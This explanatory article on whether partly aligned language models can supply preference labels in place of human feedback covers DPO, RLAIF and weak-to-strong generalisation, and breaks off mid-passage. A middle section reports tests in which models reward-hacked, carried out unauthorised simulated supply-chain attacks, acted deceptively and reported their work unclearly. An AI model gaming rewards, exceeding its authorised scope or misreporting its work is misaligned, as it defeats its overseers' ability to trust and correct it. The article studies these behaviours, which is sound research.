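# Can a partly aligned language model replace better human feedback in further alignment training?

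## What it means for a model to stand in for human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection that includes careless and mistaken answers as well as good ones. In alignment training, developers then adjust the model so that its answers match what people want. They usually do this with *preference labels*, each of which records which of two answers to a prompt is better. The labels are called human feedback if they come from people and AI feedback if they come from a language model.

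A *partly aligned* model has gone through some alignment training and can tell better answers from worse ones more often than chance, though not reliably. It could supply the labels for the next round of its own training or a stronger model's. The question is how far these labels can replace more human labels, or labels from more careful and expert people.

One reason to consider replacing human feedback with a model is cost. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the research on using fewer labels to the expense of collecting human ones in large numbers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic form of preference training.) The other reason is that people may be unable to judge the work. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people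 cannot reliably judge AI behaviour in every situation. It expects larger systems to depend on AI-assisted methods to assess answers that people cannot evaluate directly. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) raised the same concern in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, writing that human performance may limit a scoring model that learns from human preferences.

How accurate the model must be depends on which of these two reasons applies. If human labels are merely expensive, the model needs to be about as accurate as a hired labeller, and people can check a sample of its work. If the work is too hard for people to judge, the model has to be more accurate than the people who trained it, and there may be no trustworthy labels to check it against.

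### From two answers to a trained policy

In preference training, a language model is a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to each prompt $x$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The reference policy produces two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better answer in each pair.

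To turn these choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person picking answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

With a reward difference of 1, a label favours the better answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 88% when they differ by 2. Labels are therefore noisy even when labellers are careful. At a difference of 1, about 27 labels in 100 will favour the worse answer. Labels also reveal only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any of the probabilities.

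Reinforcement learning from human feedback then proceeds in two steps. Developers train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score, so that its scores make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

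The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

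This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, whose rewards differ by 1, and the reference policy produces the better one 10% of the time. The best policy produces it about 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under the best policy, no matter how high its reward is.

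Rafailov and colleagues used the solution to do away with the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z)$ for $1/(1+e^{-z})$:

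$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step in direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the derivation of DPO and credits the method with simpler and more stable training than reinforcement learning. The loss does not depend on who supplied the label, so if a model replaces the person, training proceeds in the same way and the policy learns from the model's mistakes just as it would from a person's.

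### Why an aligned model can act as a judge

The reward equation also applies to policies that didn't come from preference training. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every answer some probability, we can choose a reference policy and a value of $\beta$, and define the reward of an answer as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The best policy for that reward under the objective above is $\pi$ itself. Every such policy is therefore the solution to some preference-training problem, and comparing it with the reference policy recovers the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

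For example, suppose training raised the probability of answer A from 1% to 4% and lowered that of answer B from 2% to 1%. The ratios of new to old probability are 4 and 0.5, so the implied reward ranks A above B, although the reference policy produced B more often. At $\beta = 0.5$, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in implied reward into a 74% preference for A.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, conversely, a policy can under mild assumptions represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, again up to a constant for each prompt. Huang and colleagues use the construction to treat any language model as an imperfect reward model.

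This is why a model trained to answer well can also judge well. If training has brought a policy to the optimum for what people want, its log-ratios contain the reward that lay behind people's labels. A badly aligned policy also implies a reward, but a bad one. The mathematics guarantees that the model contains a ranking of answers, but not that the ranking is good.

In practice, developers often give a model the criteria in a prompt and ask it to write a verdict, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Yuan and colleagues had their model write a short justification and then a score out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A model's written verdict may not match its log-ratios, since a model may correctly describe a fault when asked about it and still commit it.

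### Three measures of partial alignment

"Partly aligned" is a vague phrase until someone attaches a measurement to it, and there are at least three to choose from.

*Agreement with human labels* is the simplest measure. Researchers show the model pairs of answers that people have ranked and count how often it ranks them the same way. Yuan and colleagues called this pairwise accuracy and computed it on held-out prompts with an average of 2.85 ranked answers each. Random guessing would give 50%. The realistic maximum is well below 100% because human labels are noisy. On a pair with a reward difference of 1, even a judge that knew the true rewards would match a single human label only 73% of the time.

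Better human labels can mean, for example, several judgements per comparison or judges who discuss the case. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers who compared summaries agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the most common verdict of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. A model that matches an ordinary labeller may still fall well short of labels collected in these ways.

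*Distance in expected reward* concerns the policy's answers rather than its verdicts. Let $J_\beta(\pi)$ be the value of the training objective when $r$ is the true human reward. Huang and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of the best policy, $\pi^*$, as $J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi)$. Substituting the exact solution into the objective shows that this gap equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so it is zero only when the two policies are the same. A small gap also limits how poor the *policy coverage* can be, meaning how well a policy's samples include the answers the best policy would give. The measure's weakness is that nobody observes the true reward, so the gap has to be estimated from labels, and any errors in the labels affect the estimate.

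*Failure rates on behavioural tests* can be measured without a reward function. Testers decide in advance what counts as a failure, put the model in a situation, and count how often it fails. Gray Swan, an independent AI testing startup, ran 25 scenarios to test for reward hacking, where a model exploits a gap in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

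A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Agreement counts every pair equally, while expected reward depends on how serious each mistake is and how often it comes up in the policy's own answers. A judge could match people on 99 pairs in 100 and err only where an answer conceals something the answering model did without permission, yet training on its labels could teach a policy to conceal such things every time. The pairs also come from a fixed set of answers, whereas training moves the policy towards new ones. Behavioural tests often probe situations so rare in ordinary use that they barely affect the average reward.

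Behavioural tests can give opposite results on what looks like the same trait. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's pre-release tests, which used simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced the result. The two findings are compatible because each set of tests measured something different as "staying within scope".

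OpenAI's tests of the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, had mixed results. The company had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But it missed the company's standard for staying within scope and authorisation, and for telling users clearly what work it had done. Internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Jain spoke of a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes it as one between persistence and avoiding unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. That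 seems plausible, since a model that gives up less often has more occasions to run into a limit.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI is keeping the underlying base model and will apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. If GPT-6.1 Astra hypothetically supplied the labels for that training, it might judge well whether an agent had kept going on a hard task. Its own record gives much less reason to trust its judgment of whether an agent had reported its work honestly. Partial alignment of this kind is uneven, and an average score would hide the weakness in judging honesty, which matters most for the next round of training.

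### Three claims and their fair comparisons

The claim that a model can replace human feedback may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. In each case, the fair comparison is with the same training on more or better human labels, since a model with no further training is much easier to outperform.

**A model can label its own answers for further training.** Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair for DPO. The first round used 3,964 such pairs and the second 6,942. The process still relied on human judgement, because the researchers kept an evaluation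 example only if its scores agreed with human rankings.

A fair test of replacement would have people, preferably careful ones, label the same pairs of answers that the model labelled, and then run the same DPO on their labels. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* instead compares each round's model head-to-head with those from earlier rounds and with one fine-tuned only on the human-written answers. These comparisons can show that self-labelling helps, but not that it helps more than human labels on the same pairs would have.

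**A model can label for a stronger student.** Researchers hope for *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a more capable student trained on a weaker labeller's labels outperforms the labeller. AISI lists this among the methods that move away from human ratings entirely, and adds that researchers still need evidence on when such methods work and how large the remaining errors are. Outperforming a weak labeller shows little by itself, so the comparison has to include the same student trained on correct labels, or on the best human labels available. Researchers often report the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak labeller and the correctly trained student that the weakly supervised student closes. All such tests require tasks with known answers, so they can't directly measure performance on the tasks where the method is most needed, those for which nobody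 knows the right answers.

**A model can reduce the human labels needed.** This is the most modest claim, since people still provide labels. Huang and colleagues distinguish this use of a model from ordinary training on AI feedback, which aligns a policy with a substitute for human judgement. Their method instead uses the substitute to align the policy with human preferences sooner. Researchers can test the claim by fixing the quality of the final policy and comparing the number of human labels needed with and without the model, or by fixing the number of human labels and comparing the policies. A full comparison would also account for the extra or more careful human labels that the money spent on running the model could have bought.

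All of these comparisons need a final judge that is independent of the labeller. Yuan and colleagues mainly used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to decide which of two answers was better, and carried out a similar evaluation themselves. A model evaluator is cheap and consistent, but it may share some of the labeller's errors. If both rate long or confident answers higher regardless of merit, a student that learns to write them will appear to improve.

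## How good a model's preference labels are

To find out how good a model's preference labels are, researchers can measure how often they agree with people's, or train one copy of a student on each set of labels and ask people which copy answers better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did both, using PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

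### From two answers to a label

To get a label, Lee and colleagues gave the model a prompt that began with instructions. The short version asked only which of two summaries was better, while a longer version defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, much as guidelines for human labellers do. Some prompts then gave worked examples. The prompt ended with the original text, the two summaries and the words "Preferred Summary=", so that the next word would be 1 or 2. The researchers took the model's probabilities for 1 and 2 and rescaled them to sum to one. This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second, which also shows how close the choice was.

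A model's preference can depend on which answer comes first. When the researchers swapped the two summaries and asked again, the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. To correct for this, the researchers averaged the results from both orders. If a model gives the first position a probability of 0.8 in both orders, each answer averages 0.5 and the label is a tie. A tie is wrong if one answer is better, but it does less damage than a confident label for the worse one.

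Agreement with human labels rose slightly when the model first wrote an explanation, which the researchers added to the prompt before asking for its verdict. With the longer instructions and an explanation, the largest model agreed with human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, up from 76.1% with the shortest prompt. More elaborate prompting could lower agreement. Eight worked examples cut it to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 varied explanations cut it to as little as 72.8%. With the best prompts, agreement was 69.1% for helpfulness in conversation and 72.1% for harmlessness.

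Model size affected agreement with human labellers more than prompt wording did. On summaries, agreement fell from 78.0% for the largest model to 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest. All of these summary figures cover only pairs on which the human labeller recorded high confidence, so agreement would probably be lower on an unfiltered set.

The labels then replace human ones in training. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model to reproduce the soft labels and used its scores for reinforcement learning. They also tried skipping the reward model and having the labeller score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. This takes more computation, but it avoids a reward model trained only on answers from the starting policy. They estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a commercial human labelling service.

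### Written principles in place of harmlessness labels

The instructions in a labelling prompt are also a form of human input, and one sentence in them can affect thousands of labels. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback, using a short list of human-written principles for what makes an answer harmless. In the first stage, a model answers prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour, criticises each answer using a principle and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model receives a principle and two answers to such a prompt, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Those choices serve as the harmlessness labels.

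People still wrote the principles and supplied the helpfulness labels, so the reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI labels. The resulting policy did better than one trained with supervised fine-tuning, but as Lee and colleagues point out, the study did not directly compare human and AI feedback.

A principle can replace many labels because it states what labellers would otherwise have to convey through examples, but the model still has to work out how to apply it. Suppose the principle is to choose the answer less likely to help someone commit a crime, and the prompt comes from someone locked out of their own house. People labelling a pair of answers could show that they prefer practical help here. A model that reads the principle too broadly would favour a refusal here and on every similar prompt.

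### Human and model labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues directly compared training on human labels with training on PaLM 2's labels for three tasks. For each task, they took pairs of answers that people had already compared and trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels for the same pairs. They then trained a policy against each reward model, using the policy before reinforcement learning as the baseline. Three human evaluators judged each set of answers. They ranked the summaries and the helpful conversations, and rated answers in the third task as harmful or harmless.

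| What people judged | Result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI feedback preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human feedback preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 52% | 50% |
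| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

People tend to favour longer summaries, and both trained policies wrote summaries of over 160 characters on average, against 132 for the baseline. The length adjustment estimates how often each policy would win if the two summaries were equally long. It removes more than half of the advantage over the baseline, but human and AI feedback remain close to each other.

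AI feedback did clearly better than human feedback on harmlessness, but a policy that refused every request would score 100% on this measure. The researchers also relied partly on a language model's verdicts to choose the final version of every policy, including those trained on human labels, so the results don't reflect the difference in labels alone.

In these runs the labeller was much larger than the student, so the student might have benefited from the labeller's greater ability. Two other experiments removed that advantage. In the first, the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled summaries for a student of the same size. People preferred the student to the baseline 68% of the time, or 59% after the length adjustment. The 68% was not statistically significantly different from the large labeller's 71%. In the second, on helpful conversation, the researchers used the same model as labeller and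 starting policy, and the labeller scored answers directly. People preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of the time. This is good evidence that a model's judgement can improve its answers without help from a stronger model. But neither experiment compared the student with one trained on human labels, so they don't show that a model of the same size can replace people.

Agreement with human labels did not reliably predict the quality of the final policy. On held-out summary pairs, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with people 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%, yet the policies trained with them tied. Of two labelling prompts, the one whose labels agreed with human labels more often (78.0% against 76.1%) led to a policy that people preferred 59% of the time, although its reward model agreed with people less often. Combining human and AI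 labels didn't help. A policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Better judgement or better answers to copy

A strong model can also help a student by writing answers for it to imitate. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked how much of the benefit credited to AI feedback would remain if the student could learn from such answers instead.

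Many open models at the time were trained first on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The researchers reproduced this by fine-tuning several base models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts, then using the remaining prompts for DPO with GPT-4's labels. For most base models, this raised the win rate against a fixed older model by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Results were similar when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

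The evaluation should have favoured AI feedback, because the same model gave the training labels and judged the results. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the labels fell short because of the answers being compared. They illustrate this coverage problem with a toy example of 100 possible answers, in which a weak student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile of quality and a strong teacher's around the 80th. Accurate labels on the student's own answers improve the student, but it still ends up well below a student that copies the teacher, because a label can only favour an answer in the pair and the student's samples contain almost nothing as good as the teacher's answers.

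The study had no group trained on human labels, so it can't show whether AI labels match them. It does show that a gain from AI feedback may come more from using a stronger model than from the quality of that model's judgement. That explanation doesn't fit the run in which Lee and colleagues used the same model as labeller and starting policy, because there was no stronger model to copy. The finding also offers little help to developers of the most capable model available, who have no better model to imitate. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so human labels may teach a model more than human-written answers.

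### What random errors cost

Even a model that is wrong on a quarter of pairs can provide useful labels if its errors are random, though it has to provide more of them. To see how many more, write a label as $+1$ if it favours answer 1 and $-1$ if it favours answer 2. Let $m$ be the average human label on a certain kind of pair. It is 0 if people split evenly and 1 if they always favour answer 1. Now suppose the model gives the same label as a person would with probability $p$ and the opposite label otherwise, regardless of what the answers contain. The model's average label is

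$$p\,m + (1-p)(-m) = (2p-1)\,m$$

The errors shrink the signal by a factor of $2p-1$, but they don't shrink the random variation around it. A single label has variance $1-(\text{its average})^2$. For closely matched answers, the average is near zero, so the variance is near 1 with or without the errors, and the average of $n$ labels has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. To keep the same ratio of signal to standard error when the signal is $2p-1$ times as large, the standard error must shrink by the same factor. That requires

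$$\frac{n_{\text{model}}}{n_{\text{human}}}\approx\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

At $p=0.75$, the signal is half as strong, so training needs about four times as many labels. The multiple is 1.6 at $p=0.9$ and 25 at $p=0.6$, and at $p=0.5$ no number of labels is enough. The multiple is somewhat higher for pairs that are less closely matched. For example, if people favour one answer 73% of the time, training needs 4.8 times as many labels from a model with $p=0.75$.

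At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, one human label costs as much as 11 model labels, so the model is the cheaper source as long as $p$ is above about 0.65.

Random errors also make rewards look more alike. At $p=0.75$, the reward difference between two closely matched answers appears about half its real size, so training changes the policy as if $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, were twice as large. Developers can compensate by lowering $\beta$, but that doesn't reduce the number of labels they need.

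The calculation assumes that every pair has the same chance of an error, that errors on different pairs are independent, and that developers can keep producing new pairs. New pairs are needed because a model asked about the same pair again will usually repeat its mistake. The first two assumptions are the most doubtful. If a model tends to prefer confident answers, for example, its errors will all favor those answers, and extra labels will reinforce the bias.

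If we take the agreement rates in the summary experiments as $p$, labels that are right 62.7% of the time should be worth about a fifth as much as labels that are right 78.0% of the time. Yet the model trained on the smaller labeller's labels did almost as well as the one trained on the larger labeller's. This is still compatible with the arithmetic, because the dataset's 92,000 comparisons may have been more than training required.

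### A small labeller trained on human labels

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) first trained their labeller on human preferences, whereas PaLM 2 worked from instructions alone. The labeller was OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, and the data came from a public dataset of conversations in which people had compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Tao and Li split about 100,000 pairs into two parts and used DPO to train the small model on the human labels in one part. They then used its log-ratios, the implied rewards described earlier, to label the other part. They trained larger students on these labels and matching students on the human labels for the same pairs.

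The small model agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs, but a student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 when trained on its labels and 4.63 when trained on human ones, compared with about 2.2 before any training. A separate reward model, standing in for human evaluators, gave the scores. Repeating the experiment with five different splits of the data gave averages of 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. Scores therefore typically varied by about 0.35 between runs, more than twice the gap between the averages, so it is safer to treat the two sets of labels as tied for this student. The advantage was larger for Mistral-7B, at 7.90 to 7.19, but GPT-4 also rated the two kinds of student about equal when it compared answers to 100 prompts.

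The tie is still surprising, because the small model's labels disagreed with people's 39.4% of the time. If those errors were random, the small model would need about 22 times as many labels to match people. To test the effect of random errors, Tao and Li flipped human labels at random until the same share were wrong. The student trained on the flipped labels scored only 3.91, so the small model's errors were evidently much less damaging than random ones.

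The likely reason is that the small model's disagreements with people fell mostly on pairs where the choice mattered little. Where the small model agreed with people, the reward model scored the chosen answer 2.27 points above the rejected one on average. Where it disagreed, the answer it chose scored only 0.36 points below the other. GPT-4's verdicts were also less stable on the disputed pairs. When GPT-4 was asked the same question ten times, its most common answer made up 66% of its verdicts on those pairs, compared with 84% on the pairs where the small model and people agreed.

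On 44.3% of the disputed pairs, the reward model scored the small model's choice higher than the human's. Tao and Li conclude that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgement. In one of their examples, the question was which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The small model chose an answer listing kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the human labeller chose one that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. Most people would probably prefer the list, but a reward model's scores can't show in general that people were wrong, because the reward model learned its standards from other preference labels.

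In the same study, a student trained on OPT-125M's labels also did better than one trained on GPT-4's. This doesn't make OPT-125M the better judge overall, because it had learned from human labels on the same dataset, whereas GPT-4 had only a prompt. Much of OPT-125M's success came from those human labels, even though they covered only some of the pairs.

### Giving confident labels more weight

If a labeller's errors fall mainly on close calls, its confidence should help to identify them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, March 2026) applies this idea to training. The researchers gave a small model a scoring output and trained it on 30% of a dataset's human labels. For each remaining pair, the difference between the model's scores for the two answers gives a probability $\hat p$ that the higher-scoring answer is better. The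 researchers multiplied that pair's training loss by $2\hat p-1$, which is 0 when the model is undecided ($\hat p=0.5$) and 1 when it is certain ($\hat p=1$).

Random errors shrink the signal by a factor of $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that a label is right, so it makes sense to weight each label by that factor. Suppose half of a model's labels are right 95% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. Overall accuracy is 75%, and with equal weights each label is worth a quarter of a perfect one. Weighting each label by its own $2p-1$ raises the average value to $(0.9^2+0.1^2)/2=0.41$ of a perfect label, so the same labels provide 64% more information. The gain depends on the model's stated confidence matching its real accuracy. Afzali and colleagues describe their weights as well calibrated because they always lie between 0 and 1, but weights in that range can still be poorly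 calibrated.

Their score was the share of prompts on which a reward model rated the student above a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. On the dataset of conversations, students from the OPT family averaged 59.9% with human labels, 61.2% with unweighted model labels and 64.8% with weighted ones. Students from the newer Qwen family averaged 67.3%, 68.1% and 73.1%. The method was also compared with training on all the human labels, including those the small model had learned from. With an OPT student, weighted labels averaged 68.8% over four datasets and human labels 66.4%, though on the full conversation dataset human labels scored higher, at 71.9% to 69.9%. The boldest claim, that using 20% of the human labels beat using all of them, rests on a single run with scores of 70.3% and 69.7%.

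There are also reasons to be cautious about the other comparisons. When the researchers repeated Tao and Li's labelling method as a baseline, the small OPT model's labels on the conversation dataset matched people's only 52.1% of the time. Yet students trained on labels of this kind outscored those trained on human labels on average. Labels so close to chance can hardly teach a student what people prefer, so something else probably explains the scores. Different starting points may also have affected them, since each student was first fine-tuned on the answers its own labeller had chosen. In addition, the labels reported as "human" for UltraFeedback, one of the study's datasets, came from GPT-4.

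The gain from using the model's confidence could also come from the choice of pairs. A small model tends to be confident when one answer is clearly better, and such pairs may make better training examples whoever labels them. Training on human labels for the same pairs, weighted the same way, would show whether the gain comes from the labels or the pairs.

### Better than which human labels?

Human labellers also disagree with one another, so a model can fail to match a label without being wrong. Lee and colleagues quote a human agreement rate of 73–77% for the summary dataset and conclude that a model with 78% agreement performs well in absolute terms. But their 78% comes from pairs on which the human labeller was confident. People would probably agree with one another more often on those pairs too, so the comparison overstates how well the model does relative to people.

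If disagreements come from random mistakes about a single right answer, agreement rates can be converted into accuracy. Suppose two people are each right with probability $q$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $h$ satisfies

$$2h-1=(2q-1)^2$$

An agreement rate of 75% between two people implies that each is right with probability $q$ of about 85%. By the same reasoning, a model that is right with probability $p$ agrees with a person at a rate $a$ given by $2a-1=(2p-1)(2q-1)$. If the people who labelled the conversations were this accurate, the 60.6% agreement that Tao and Li measured would mean the small model was right about 65% of the time. Noise in the human labels would then explain only a small part of the disagreement, and the small model would still be a much worse judge than one person, however well its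 students scored.

If their errors were independent, three such people taking a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. The same assumption would roughly predict the gain that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found from taking the majority of three labellers. All the comparisons here used existing datasets of ordinary labels, so they don't show whether AI feedback can replace more careful human feedback.

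The final human evaluations are also noisy. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the three people ranking each set of answers had a Kendall's $W$ of 0.6 to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1 where three people ranking at random would average about 0.33. This range corresponds to an average correlation of 0.4 to 0.55 between two people's rankings. Raters who agree this much can detect a large difference between policies but could easily miss a small one.

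People can disagree about which answer is better without either being wrong, as when one wants a blunt answer and another a tactful one. A model that always favours tact would label more consistently than a group of people, and a student model could learn from its labels more easily, but it would learn only one side's preference. Which side that is would depend on the preference built into the labelling model or its instructions. Lee and colleagues see a related danger in medicine, law and employment, where biases passed on from the labeller could do serious harm. For those fields, they recommend treating labels from trained human experts who follow strict policies as the gold standard.

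## When a student becomes better aligned than its labeller

A student sometimes ends up better than the model that labelled its training data, which is possible because it doesn't copy all of the labeller's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named and measured this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The OpenAI researchers were thinking of a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Nobody could test that directly, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the more capable model.

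### Labeller, student and ceiling

Each experiment starts from a task with known answers. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of the data, and that model then labels the other half. A large model fresh from pretraining is the student and learns from the small model's labels. The researchers also fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels, and its score serves as a ceiling for the student. The performance gap recovered is

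$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{labeller}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{labeller}}$$

If the labeller is right on 60% of questions, the student on 70% and the ceiling model on 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its labeller, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with entirely correct labels. When the labeller's and ceiling model's scores are close, a small change in the student's score changes the PGR a lot. With the labeller at 60% and the ceiling at 64%, one percentage point changes it by 0.25.

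Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The first was answering questions from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted so that each question had two possible answers. The second was finding the best next move in chess. The third was predicting which of two answers a person had preferred, using the data on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models.

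| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak labellers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess | Near 0% with the smallest labellers, over 40% when labeller and student were close | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers |

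Students nearly always did better than their labellers, but they improved least at predicting human preferences, the task closest to alignment training. For this task, the ceiling model was trained on human preference labels, so it is also the fair baseline for judging whether a model's labels can replace human feedback. The students fell well short of it. For example, if a labeller agreed with people on 60% of pairs and the ceiling model on 70%, a student that recovered 10% of the gap would agree with them on only 61%.

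Random noise in the human labels used for testing can't by itself explain the low PGR, because it pulls all three scores towards 50% by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. For example, if the test labels are right 90% of the time, scores of 60%, 70% and 80% become 58%, 66% and 74%, and the PGR is still 0.5. Noise in the training labels might have played a part. Burns and colleagues left open why the language and preference results differ.

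These results seem to conflict with those of Tao and Li, whose students did about as well on a small model's labels as on human ones. But Tao and Li scored the answers their students wrote, while Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy with it. Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model doesn't reliably lead to a better policy, so a reward model with a low PGR might still be good enough to train with. It might also do worse than its accuracy suggests, because training pushes a policy towards answers the reward model overrates.

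### Letting the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the labeller even where the labeller is wrong. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. The training target for each question becomes a mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{weak}}+\alpha\,\hat f$$

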